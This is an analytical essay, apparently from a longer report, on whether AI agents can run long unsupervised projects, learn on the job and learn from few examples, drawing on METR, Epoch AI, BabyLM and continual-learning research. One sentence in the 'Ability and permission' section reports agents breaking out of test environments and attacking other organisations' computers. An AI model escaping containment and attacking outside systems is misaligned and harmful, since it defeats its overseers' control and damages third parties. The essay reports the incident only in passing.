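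The right threshold depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. A researcher who can spot a bad result in five minutes gains a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. Researchers do find agents useful. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. When researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But nobody spots an unsupervised agent's bad results, so Naam's stricter threshold is more relevant to the claim in this section.

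Naam's argument doesn't show that the gap will last. If OpenAI's 50% point kept doubling every five months, it would reach 40 hours in the summer of 2028. He grants that seven doublings can close even a hundredfold gap. But he doubts whether performance will improve nearly as fast on real work as on benchmarks, and a few months of data from one company aren't enough to settle that.

### Faster research at Anthropic

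Anthropic's figures look like the strongest evidence against the claim. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. But it uses "leads" for work under human supervision, and it used its own models to rate the work. The figure also measures a share of activity, not how many projects Claude began or what proportion had results that a person accepted without changes.

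An outside study by four METR researchers supports the view that something important has changed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that they spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, where they saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

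METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses that this share is uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees had put little thought into their answers and because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the whole company.

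Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors. The philosopher Toby Ord used the public evidence to estimate a lower speed-up of about 1.4. His estimate allows for the much larger training run behind Claude Mythos, since larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the public scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. If so, readers must rely on METR's judgement. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace.

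Even if METR's estimate is exactly right, it doesn't overturn the claim about unsupervised projects. Suppose agents take over a share f of the work and do it s times as fast as people. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents do 60% of the work ten times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, even if people choose every question and judge every result in the other 40%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that the gains came mainly from assistance and not from "fully autonomous contributions". METR did see signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

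One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found very promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each idea has a 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will work. But someone has to recognise which ideas work. Anthropic's researchers do that now, and METR's judgement tasks measured a similar skill.

METR's finding about speed also concerns tasks with clear right answers. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that performance on tasks that are hard to check may not have improved in the same way. Rodriguez makes a similar point about the Anthropic study but adds that benchmarks can miss progress as well as exaggerate it. Scores on mathematics tests haven't begun rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve famous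 open problems.

### Ability and permission

Company policy may explain some of the missing evidence better than the systems' limits do. In 2026 developers restricted how their most capable models could operate without supervision, after agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. A model that needs a person's approval for each experiment cannot show whether it could work independently for a week.

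When someone intervenes in an agent's task, they might approve an action, supply a password or tell the agent that its approach is wrong. Only the last is evidence that the agent couldn't manage alone. Published figures don't separate these cases well, so OpenAI's intervention share could overstate how much correction its agents need. OpenAI also said in its September post that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. That describes how the company divides the work, and it would be true even if the agents were good at both tasks.

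A lack of permission can't explain the other failures. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were allowed to write a paper, and models were allowed to design evaluations for METR's staff. Both delivered work, but the people who received it didn't think it was good enough.

### A test that would overturn the claim

A convincing test would need about 60 projects from organisations that want the results. The people who need the work should write the briefs before they know which system will receive them, at the length they would normally send to a contractor. Each project should be one that independent professionals estimate would take at least 40 hours. The projects could include research questions, software without existing tests, market studies and policy analysis, but no field should supply more than a quarter of them.

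Skilled people should receive the same briefs, because some projects will fail for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a client may turn out to want something impossible. If professionals satisfy the client in only 60% of cases, an agent that does so in 50% is close to their level.

The agent could ask the client up to ten questions in writing. The client could explain facts and preferences but could not see drafts, suggest methods or comment on progress. A technician could restart a broken computer, and a safety monitor could block dangerous actions, as long as neither gave the agent advice. The organisers would publish every message. They should also run the test in an isolated environment where the developer allows its model to work without approvals. Otherwise, the agent could again fail only because it lacked permission to act.

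Testers also need to choose the system carefully, because the newest model may not be the most useful. In *AI #197*, thezvi considers GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and finds it intelligent, but thinks it has become less useful in many ways and still mostly works with Claude Opus 5.5. Testers should try several models and scaffolds on practice projects, then commit to one combination before the real test begins. If they ran five systems and reported only the best result, part of the success would come from luck or a person's choice.

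The client and two outside specialists would judge each delivery without knowing whether it came from a person or an agent. A project would pass if the client accepted it for its intended use with no corrections and at least one specialist found no serious error. The specialists are needed because a client can accept a fluent report without noticing that its main conclusion is wrong. The client should also review the work again after three months, when it may be clear whether the advice was good.

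To overturn the claim, the agent would have to succeed on at least 37 of the 60 projects. If its true success rate were 50%, it would do that well less than 5% of the time.

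## Learning on the job

New employees usually know a company's software and habits well after six months, but an AI agent that starts with the same gaps will still have them unless someone supplies the missing knowledge. The agent lacks continual learning, the ability to gain lasting skill from experience during use without losing earlier abilities. Nobody has publicly shown a deep-learning system that builds up skill over months in one job, as an employee does, though some critics go too far in saying that these systems cannot learn anything once their training ends.

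### Why a model does not keep what it experiences

A deployed model has two kinds of memory, its fixed weights and its context window, and nothing passes from the window to the weights. Models can still learn quickly within a session. In ARC-AGI-3's small, unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing essays with a model whose suggestions are bad for the first few paragraphs. They improve once he has shown it his own versions, but the model loses everything it picked up about his style when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories and can hold a conversation but cannot form new ones.

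A longer context window postpones the problem but takes a lot of memory. As a transformer runs, it stores intermediate results for every token in the window. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel puts this at 320 kilobytes per token for a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. A million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes for a single user. By contrast, the model's weights have less than a tenth of a bit of storage for each of the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on. Newer designs store less per token, but a job produces a lot of material. Patel also says that an hour of video uses about a million tokens. Six months of full-time video editing is about 1,000 hours, or a billion tokens, which is a thousand times what Claude Fable 5.2's window can hold. An agent would not need every frame, but it would need some way to choose which parts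 to keep.

### Catastrophic forgetting

One way for a network to learn on the job is to keep training its weights on new experience, but this can destroy what it knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it estimates the hours a repair will take as w₁ + w₂x, where x is 1 for an old machine and 0 for a new one. Old machines take six hours. The weights start at zero, and the first round of training uses only old machines. Each error changes both weights equally, so training ends with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 3, which gives the right answer for old machines.

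The second round uses only new machines, which take one hour. Since x is 0, only w₁ affects the estimate, and training lowers it from 3 to 1. The network is now right about new machines, but its estimate for old ones has fallen from six hours to four. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5 would be right for both, so the network had the capacity for both tasks. Training didn't find those weights because the second round contained no old machines to reveal the error.

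Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale, because each weight contributes to many abilities. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to add 1 to other digits, then to add 2. After one round of training on adding 2, it could no longer add 1 properly. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, forgetting is just as inevitable in today's language models, and there is some evidence that it is worse in larger ones.

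### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new things, which is a separate problem from forgetting old ones. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The tasks did not get harder, and the researchers tested the network only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower the score. Yet in a 2023 preprint of the work, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model.

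Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the network had stopped responding to any input and the weights had grown large, which slows further learning. When they kept resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, networks went on learning.

Clare Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2024 that loss of plasticity has several independent causes. They largely prevented it in their tests by combining two ordinary techniques, rescaling the signals inside the network and keeping its weights small. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the *Nature* paper, has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their goal as agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

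These experiments used networks far smaller than a frontier model, and developers commonly train language models with both techniques that Lyle's team combined. Loss of plasticity is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than forgetting for a model that has to learn one job, though it could matter more for a model that kept learning for years.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

The simplest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. If the repair network trained on old and new machines in turn, its weights would settle at the correct values, 1 and 5. But replay requires storing the old data and paying to train on it again. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied a case at the engineering company Bosch where keeping all the sensor data was impractical. Over five years, Bosch's models had to cover 25 product configurations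 as each entered production. Continual-learning methods predicted better than the alternatives, including a separate model for each configuration, and cut cost-related measures by more than 40%. Networks can learn after deployment, at least when the task is narrow and engineers arrange the data.

Another approach protects the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. In elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, training on a new task minimises

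new error + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, Fᵢ is its importance to that task, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Both weights of the repair network are equally important for old machines. If λ and each Fᵢ are 1, training on new machines with squared error ends at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. The network then estimates two hours for a new machine, where the correct answer is one, and five for an old machine, where it is six. It has forgotten half as much as it would have without protection, but it has also learned half as much. The right solution requires w₂ to rise to 5, and the method can't reach it because it protects each weight separately.

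Developers can also freeze the old weights and add new ones. The repair network could keep both weights at 3 and subtract 2 whenever the machine is new. This works perfectly as long as there is a way to tell when the machine is new. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method for language models, adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. The publication *Transformer* compares the added weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, and points out that it would take far too many to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that such methods could still teach a model the kind of preferences Patel wants it to learn.

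Google researchers have tried changing the network itself. Titans, from December 2024, has a memory module that adjusts its weights during use when the input is surprising. Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends the idea. In its model, Hope, some parts update quickly to absorb new information, while others change slowly to preserve older knowledge. The researchers gave models two languages with little available text, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a standard model forgot the first language when given the second, but a version whose memory updated at three speeds remembered it almost as well as if it had learned only that one.

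The largest version of Hope has 1.3 billion weights, which is tiny compared with a frontier model. Ali Behrouz, the lead author of Nested Learning, said he doubted that his results were enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the publication Transformer that the results were not a breakthrough and probably made the model "forget a little bit less". He added that people still have to feed such models neatly packaged data. Deployment is also a practical problem, because companies serve many users at once with one set of weights, and a model that learned separately for each user would need a different set for each.

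Patel thinks a method called on-policy self-distillation could move experience into the weights after a session. A model with a week of work in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model without that context is the student. The student attempts real tasks, and training adjusts its weights until it predicts the same next tokens as the teacher. This needs no automatic score, so it could work for jobs that a computer can't check. But the student would also copy any wrong lessons the teacher had drawn, and learning through weight updates still takes far more examples than a person needs. Patel's example of learning from live use is the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor. It learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same aim of predicting which edits users will accept, while one person's job provides far less data.

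Most agents therefore rely on written notes, which the scaffold loads into the context window next time. This works well for facts, such as where a company keeps its test data, but Patel doubts that it works for skills. He compares it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong. He also complains that Claude Code often reversed an improvement he had worked hard on, because the summary of the session left out the reason for it.

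### Ten games of *Earthborne Rangers*

The best public evidence on whether notes can produce skill comes from EBR-bench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly play the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains that the game was chosen because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised good play, and because it uses cards and text more than spatial reasoning. The part of the game used in the test has 21 possible objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through once.

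In July 2026 Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement with practice at a game. The agents received the rules, a card database and a map, and they could keep notes. They played 10 or 30 times, but only the last fifth of the games counted, so they had good reason to experiment early on.

One reason was that the agents never got better at avoiding "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and lasts about 15 rounds a day. Random play takes 3.5 and lasts about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and lasted fewer than eight. The agents also hardly experimented with their decks, although a strong deck may be able to score twice as much as a weak one. Each model used a single deck type, out of 32 basic ones, in at least half of its practice games.

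Epoch AI then gave the agents an experienced player's advice, but the advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. So the agents had trouble acting on good notes as well as taking them, though a later, more detailed guide helped them more.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current test, in which an agent plays eight practice games and two scored ones, and the better score counts. To measure learning, Epoch AI also runs the same model with only two games and tells it to score as highly as possible immediately. The difference between the two results is the gain from practice. This is a good design because a model that simply plays better will do better in both versions. In July the gains were around zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two to three.

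Epoch AI also paid 15 people $30 an hour to play under similar conditions, and 13 of them finished. The best scored 21 out of 21. Epoch AI says that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, frontier models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. Much of that performance may come from skill the models had at the start rather than from learning. The learning gains of people and models are hard to compare, because Epoch AI measured the human gains from each person's first two games, which the players knew would not count.

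Astra's scores jumped largely because it worked out how to exploit one card, which let it avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned it in September because it wanted the benchmark to measure broad learning, not whether a model can find "one weird trick". The ban does exclude a real form of learning, since an employer would be glad of a worker who found such a trick. But managing fatigue takes many small judgements, which are closer to what people mean by skill than one discovery that is easy to write down. Epoch AI doesn't say whether the card was banned when Opus 5.5 made its gain of five, so part of that gain could have come from the trick.

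Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark in July, praised the game but found that the test was "under-eliciting" continual learning. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes and warning them before the scaffold shortened their context. Epoch AI declined because it wants to know whether models manage this without help, but it accepts that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most they could learn.

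Memory settings affect the scores. Shortening the context earlier, at 250,000 tokens, raised GPT-5.5's result by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. These are changes of 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, about as much as most frontier models gained from practice. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 games instead of 10, but dropped them in September because the extra practice made little difference. An employee's learning also slows down, but seldom after only ten attempts at a job that can take dozens of attempts to master.

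### Does EdgeBench measure learning or search?

*EdgeBench* (2026), a study by the Seed research team at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, gives a much more optimistic picture. It reports that the speed at which agents learn from their environment doubles about every three months. The benchmark has 134 tasks, including scientific data analysis, large programming jobs and formal proofs. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours, submitting attempts and getting feedback from a hidden judge.

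The doubling claim is based on 18 of those tasks and only two hours of work on each. The team chose tasks on which different models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points out of 100, and defined learning speed as the points gained in two hours. That gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Starting from similar scores reduces the effect of prior knowledge but doesn't remove it, because a better programmer will improve a bad first draft faster without having learned any more from the feedback.

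The scores also count only the best result so far, so they can never fall. An agent that tried random changes and kept the best would appear to improve. In one 12-hour run, a GPT-5.5 agent's best score for reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal rose from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions raised that score by at least a tenth of a point.

The team tested this objection on 17 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each task either for 12 hours without a break or in six two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch. The best of the six attempts averaged 36.1 points, while the continuous run averaged 43.0. Repeated sampling therefore can't explain the whole improvement, and what the agent kept from earlier in the run added about seven points.

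However, the agent kept its files as well as its experience, so its results could improve through saved work even if it hadn't become more skilled. The testers could separate the effects of saved work and learning by giving the agent a new task of the same kind, letting it keep its notes but not its earlier work, and comparing it with a fresh copy. EdgeBench measures a mixture of search, saved work and learning within one task. It is good evidence that agents use feedback increasingly well, but it doesn't show that they carry that benefit to the next task.

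### Deep obstacle or engineering problem?

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His test was whether, after six months, an AI video editor would understand his channel and audience as well as a human editor would. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company to work on the problem. He says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that there is no very good mechanism for a model to update its knowledge after a failure.

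Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, doubts that the obstacle is so fundamental. In February 2026 he told Patel that broad training and learning within the context window might be enough for most purposes. His main example was programming, where a model can read a whole codebase at once while a new engineer might need months to learn it. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete written record, which most jobs lack. Amodei also saw a good chance that continual learning itself would be solved within a year or two. For Patel's video editor, he guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds.

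The argument about codebases is strong for programming, but OpenAI's own agents still fail at most research tasks of four to eight hours, which suggests that reading the code is not always enough. Patel's objection also has weaknesses. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's 2025 essay that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. He argued that reinforcement learning does something similar, but that models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt. If he is right, the gap is one of degree and could close gradually, and the gains on EBR-bench have looked gradual so far.

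The boldest forecast came from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, whom Transformer quotes as predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. He gave no test for "satisfying", but a gain of five objectives in a board game is far from a solution. The forecast will probably turn out wrong unless a developer announces something much better before the end of the year.

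Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" and that human experts do the learning for them, by choosing data and planning each stage of training. They propose a design in which System A would learn by observing and System B by acting. System M would control when to use each and what to learn from, which engineers do now. A process modelled on evolution would select the starting state of A and B and the rules of M. The proposal is a research plan without a working system. A working version would probably still be deep learning, since most of the methods it builds on train neural networks. Their argument is therefore a criticism of how companies build models now, and it doesn't show that networks can never learn on the job.

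### What is left of the claim

Different versions of the claim get different verdicts.

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A network cannot learn after its first training | Overturned | Bosch's maintenance models learned new products and still worked on the old ones |
| A deployed language model keeps nothing after a session | Standing for the bare network, overturned for the whole system | The weights stay fixed, but a scaffold can reload notes |
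| Agents do not get better at an unfamiliar game with practice | Overturned | Opus 5.5 gained five objectives on EBR-bench |
| No AI system builds lasting skill over months as an employee does | Standing | No public trial has shown it |

The case of Patel's video editor suggests a way to test the last claim. Thirty employers in different fields could each take on an agent and a newly hired person for six months, giving both the same work and the same everyday feedback. The agent could keep notes or update its weights, since employers care about the work, not where the memory is stored. But nobody would be allowed to write special training tasks for the agent or tidy its notes. The developer also couldn't replace the model with a newer one, because the work might then improve without any learning on the job.

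After six months, the agent and the employee would complete a new set of assignments, along with a fresh copy of the agent and another new recruit. The employer would grade the work without knowing who had done it. The claim would be refuted if, on average, the experienced agent outscored its fresh copy by at least as much as the experienced employee outscored the new recruit. To rule out forgetting, the agent would also have to do the kind of work it did in the first month as well as before.

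A developer might hesitate to enter a model for this test if it changes its own weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests run before release may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning, and users could teach it bad behaviour as well as good. An agent that relied only on notes would not need its model retrained and could take the same test now.

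## Learning from few examples

A single job supplies few examples to learn from, so it matters whether deep learning is as "data hungry" as Marcus called it in the first of his ten challenges. The phrase lumps together three quantities, and the answer is different for each: the data needed to train a network from scratch, the examples a trained model needs in its context window, and the attempts it needs in reinforcement learning.

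### A child's words and a model's tokens

A common estimate is that a child has heard about 100 million words by early adolescence. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest totals any developer has disclosed. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the child's total.

This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because the two learners end up knowing different things. Qwen3 covers 119 languages, as well as programming, law and medicine, a range no adolescent comes close to. A fairer comparison would measure how much data each learner needs to reach the same ability.

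Children also learn from their senses. LeCun calculated in 2024 that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has therefore taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, about 50 times the text used to train the largest language models of the time. But most of what the eye receives hardly changes from one moment to the next, and blind children still learn to talk.

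Evolution may have given children a head start, much as earlier training would. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes, far too little to store a training set. It could still hold a good design for a learner, including the built-in expectations about grammar that the linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued for. People would still need less data than models do, but such a design would explain why.

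### What models learn from a child's supply

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, makes a fairer comparison by limiting the training data. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for this year's two main tracks and adds a third track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

BLiMP, the main grammar test, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed several years of results. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual adults score close to 90%.

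The gap between models and people is wider on harder grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front and leave the first where it was. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after some 50 million words. Models trained on 10 to 50 million words did barely better than chance at forming questions, and more data didn't help. Bazin and colleagues also found that transcripts of speech to children did not consistently help models more than Wikipedia did, which suggests that children get something from such speech that these models do not.

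The models also do best on grammar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces leading scores from the 10-million-word track as of 8 September. The paper's own model led with an average of 42.25 over nine measures, 0.45 points ahead of the best rival. The ten models listed scored between 36 and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5%. They scored between 17 and 29% on keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, where guessing would give 20% if the test still offers five answers, as it did in 2025.

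Progress in training language models on 100 million words has been slow. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that no new entry in the 100-million-word track beat the best baseline, which used the previous year's winning design and averaged 43.5. The best new entry averaged 39.0. Adding pictures didn't help either, since the only new entry in the image track scored below both of that track's baselines.

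Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, tried a new network design that handles the relations between words separately from the words themselves. A 1999 experiment by Marcus and colleagues inspired the design. After listening for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as ABA, seven-month-olds could tell it from ABB in syllables they had never heard. The new design was a modest improvement. It beat a standard GPT-2 network on most tests and ranked sixth of 55 entries when they wrote the paper.

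Some of the larger gains depend on help from models trained on far more text than a child encounters. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) beat the multilingual track's baseline by 11 points and ranked first at submission. It used a larger network that processed text letter by letter, but it also used a large language model to summarize and translate the training text. Children have teachers too, but no teacher has read trillions of words. The result is therefore better evidence that large models can help train small ones than that small models can learn from as little data as a child.

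The claim still holds for models trained from scratch, because no model trained on only as many words as a child encounters matches people across a broad set of language tests.

### Limited data and unlimited computing

BabyLM also limits how often a model may see the same text. Commercial developers have no such rule, but they are short of new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing used for training grows fourfold a year.

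Kim's team at Stanford trained networks on 200 million tokens of text, with no limit on computing. The usual approach is to repeat the text and enlarge the network, but past a certain point the network memorizes the text and gets worse at predicting other text. The team solved this by using up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. They then trained several networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. By their estimate, the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well.

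That estimate is for the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large networks, which nobody can build. But a practical version keeps much of the gain. Kim and colleagues trained one small network to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage. They also continued training an existing model on mathematics, and got better results from 4 billion tokens than the usual method got from 73 billion.

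qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a tenfold gain. Ten networks with 1.8 billion weights each, trained on 100 million tokens, together matched an ordinary model trained on 1 billion. This is the project's own claim.

Other researchers try to get more from the same text by repeating or paraphrasing it. According to *q0* (2026), earlier work found that repeated text is nearly as useful as new text for about four passes and then loses its value. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a formula for when to switch from repeating a text to paraphrasing it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that paraphrases also add to the benefit of averaging several networks, lowering the loss by at least a further 0.12. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so a drop of 0.12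 raises the geometric mean of that probability by about 13%.

A tenfold gain in data efficiency would save developers a great deal, but it wouldn't bring a model trained on as many words as a child encounters close to an adolescent's ability. Those 100 million words would train the model about as well as a little over 1 billion tokens do now. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on roughly 10 billion tokens, and GPT-2 could not sensibly continue "Three plus five equals".

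### One example of a new character

Difficulty learning from a single example was once a standard argument against deep learning. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published the best-known test in *Science* in 2015, using 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. A person or program saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 that someone else had drawn. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, and a standard deep network was wrong 13.5% of the time. Lake's team also wrote a program that worked out which pen strokes could have produced the character, and its error rate was 3.3%.

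Two years later, Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported a neural network with a 1.5% error rate. Like Lake and Baroni's later transformer, it had been trained on many small tasks of the same kind. In a 2019 review, Lake's team agreed that networks had become good at choosing the matching character, though often after training on more characters than the original rules allowed. They found much less progress on the other tasks, such as drawing a new example or inventing a character that would fit an alphabet. The claim about recognition has been overturned, but testing today's models on the other tasks would require newly invented alphabets, since the originals have been public for a decade.

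### Examples in the context window

Language models made learning from a few examples routine. GPT-3 answered 34% of three-digit additions correctly with no examples in its context, 66% with one and 80% with fifty.

One objection is that GPT-3 could already add, and the examples only showed it what kind of answer was wanted. A 2022 study by Sewon Min and colleagues gives this some support. When they gave models examples with random, mostly wrong labels, scores hardly fell on many classification tasks. The models had evidently learned the format from the examples, not the task.

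Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, is a better test because there is almost no Kalamang text online. In 2024 Google put a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences into the context window of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, though it was worse in the other direction. Seth Aycock and colleagues later tested this method themselves and found that the models learned almost entirely from the translated sentences and hardly at all from the explanations of grammar.

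Contrary to one claimed limit, a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples, but it needs a lot of training data to acquire this ability. The ability depends partly on circuits called induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that these circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times the number of words a child hears. BabyLM's organizers had hoped to replace some of their tests with simple prompts, but gave up because models trained on BabyLM's small amount of text could not reliably learn from the context window.

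### How little a final reward tells the learner

In reinforcement learning, a model may work for hours and find out only at the end whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is one bit when success and failure are equally likely, and less the more predictable the result is. Suppose the model has to find the one strategy that works among 1,024, which takes ten bits.

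| Chance of success | Most information per attempt | Fewest attempts for ten bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 22 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 124 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 877 |

Real training needs many more attempts than this, because the reward doesn't show which of the thousands of steps determined the outcome. Training raises or lowers the probability of all the steps together.

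Imitation gives the learner much more information. If a model gives each correct token in a worked solution a probability of one-quarter, each token carries two bits, and a solution of 10,000 tokens carries 20,000 bits. That is about 250,000 times as much as the result of one attempt with a 1% chance of success. The ratio is smaller if only useful information is counted, because much of the solution's information concerns wording that doesn't matter. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in 2025 that this kind of reinforcement learning is like "sucking supervision through a straw".

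Training therefore takes many attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model that improved so much on competition mathematics, for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. A student who solved ten problems a day would solve 36,500 in ten years.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always need more practice than a person, however. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero, which learned old Atari video games from two hours of play each. Its median score across 26 games was slightly above that of human testers who had practised for about as long. It made better use of each game by learning to predict what would happen next and using those predictions to plan. But Atari games award points frequently, whereas the only feedback on a research project may come after a week.

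The claim that networks need more attempts than people to learn a task through reinforcement learning no longer holds for simple games with frequent rewards. But nobody has shown a network that learns long tasks this way in as few attempts as a person needs.

### Sutskever's argument and the reply

Sutskever told Patel that models generalize much worse than people, and pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He also compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks models are a more extreme version of the first.

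Sutskever also considered whether evolution could explain why people need fewer examples than models. He thought it might for sight and movement, because our ancestors needed both for millions of years. But they didn't need mathematics or programming until very recently, and people still learn these quickly and reliably. He concluded that people may have a better learning method.

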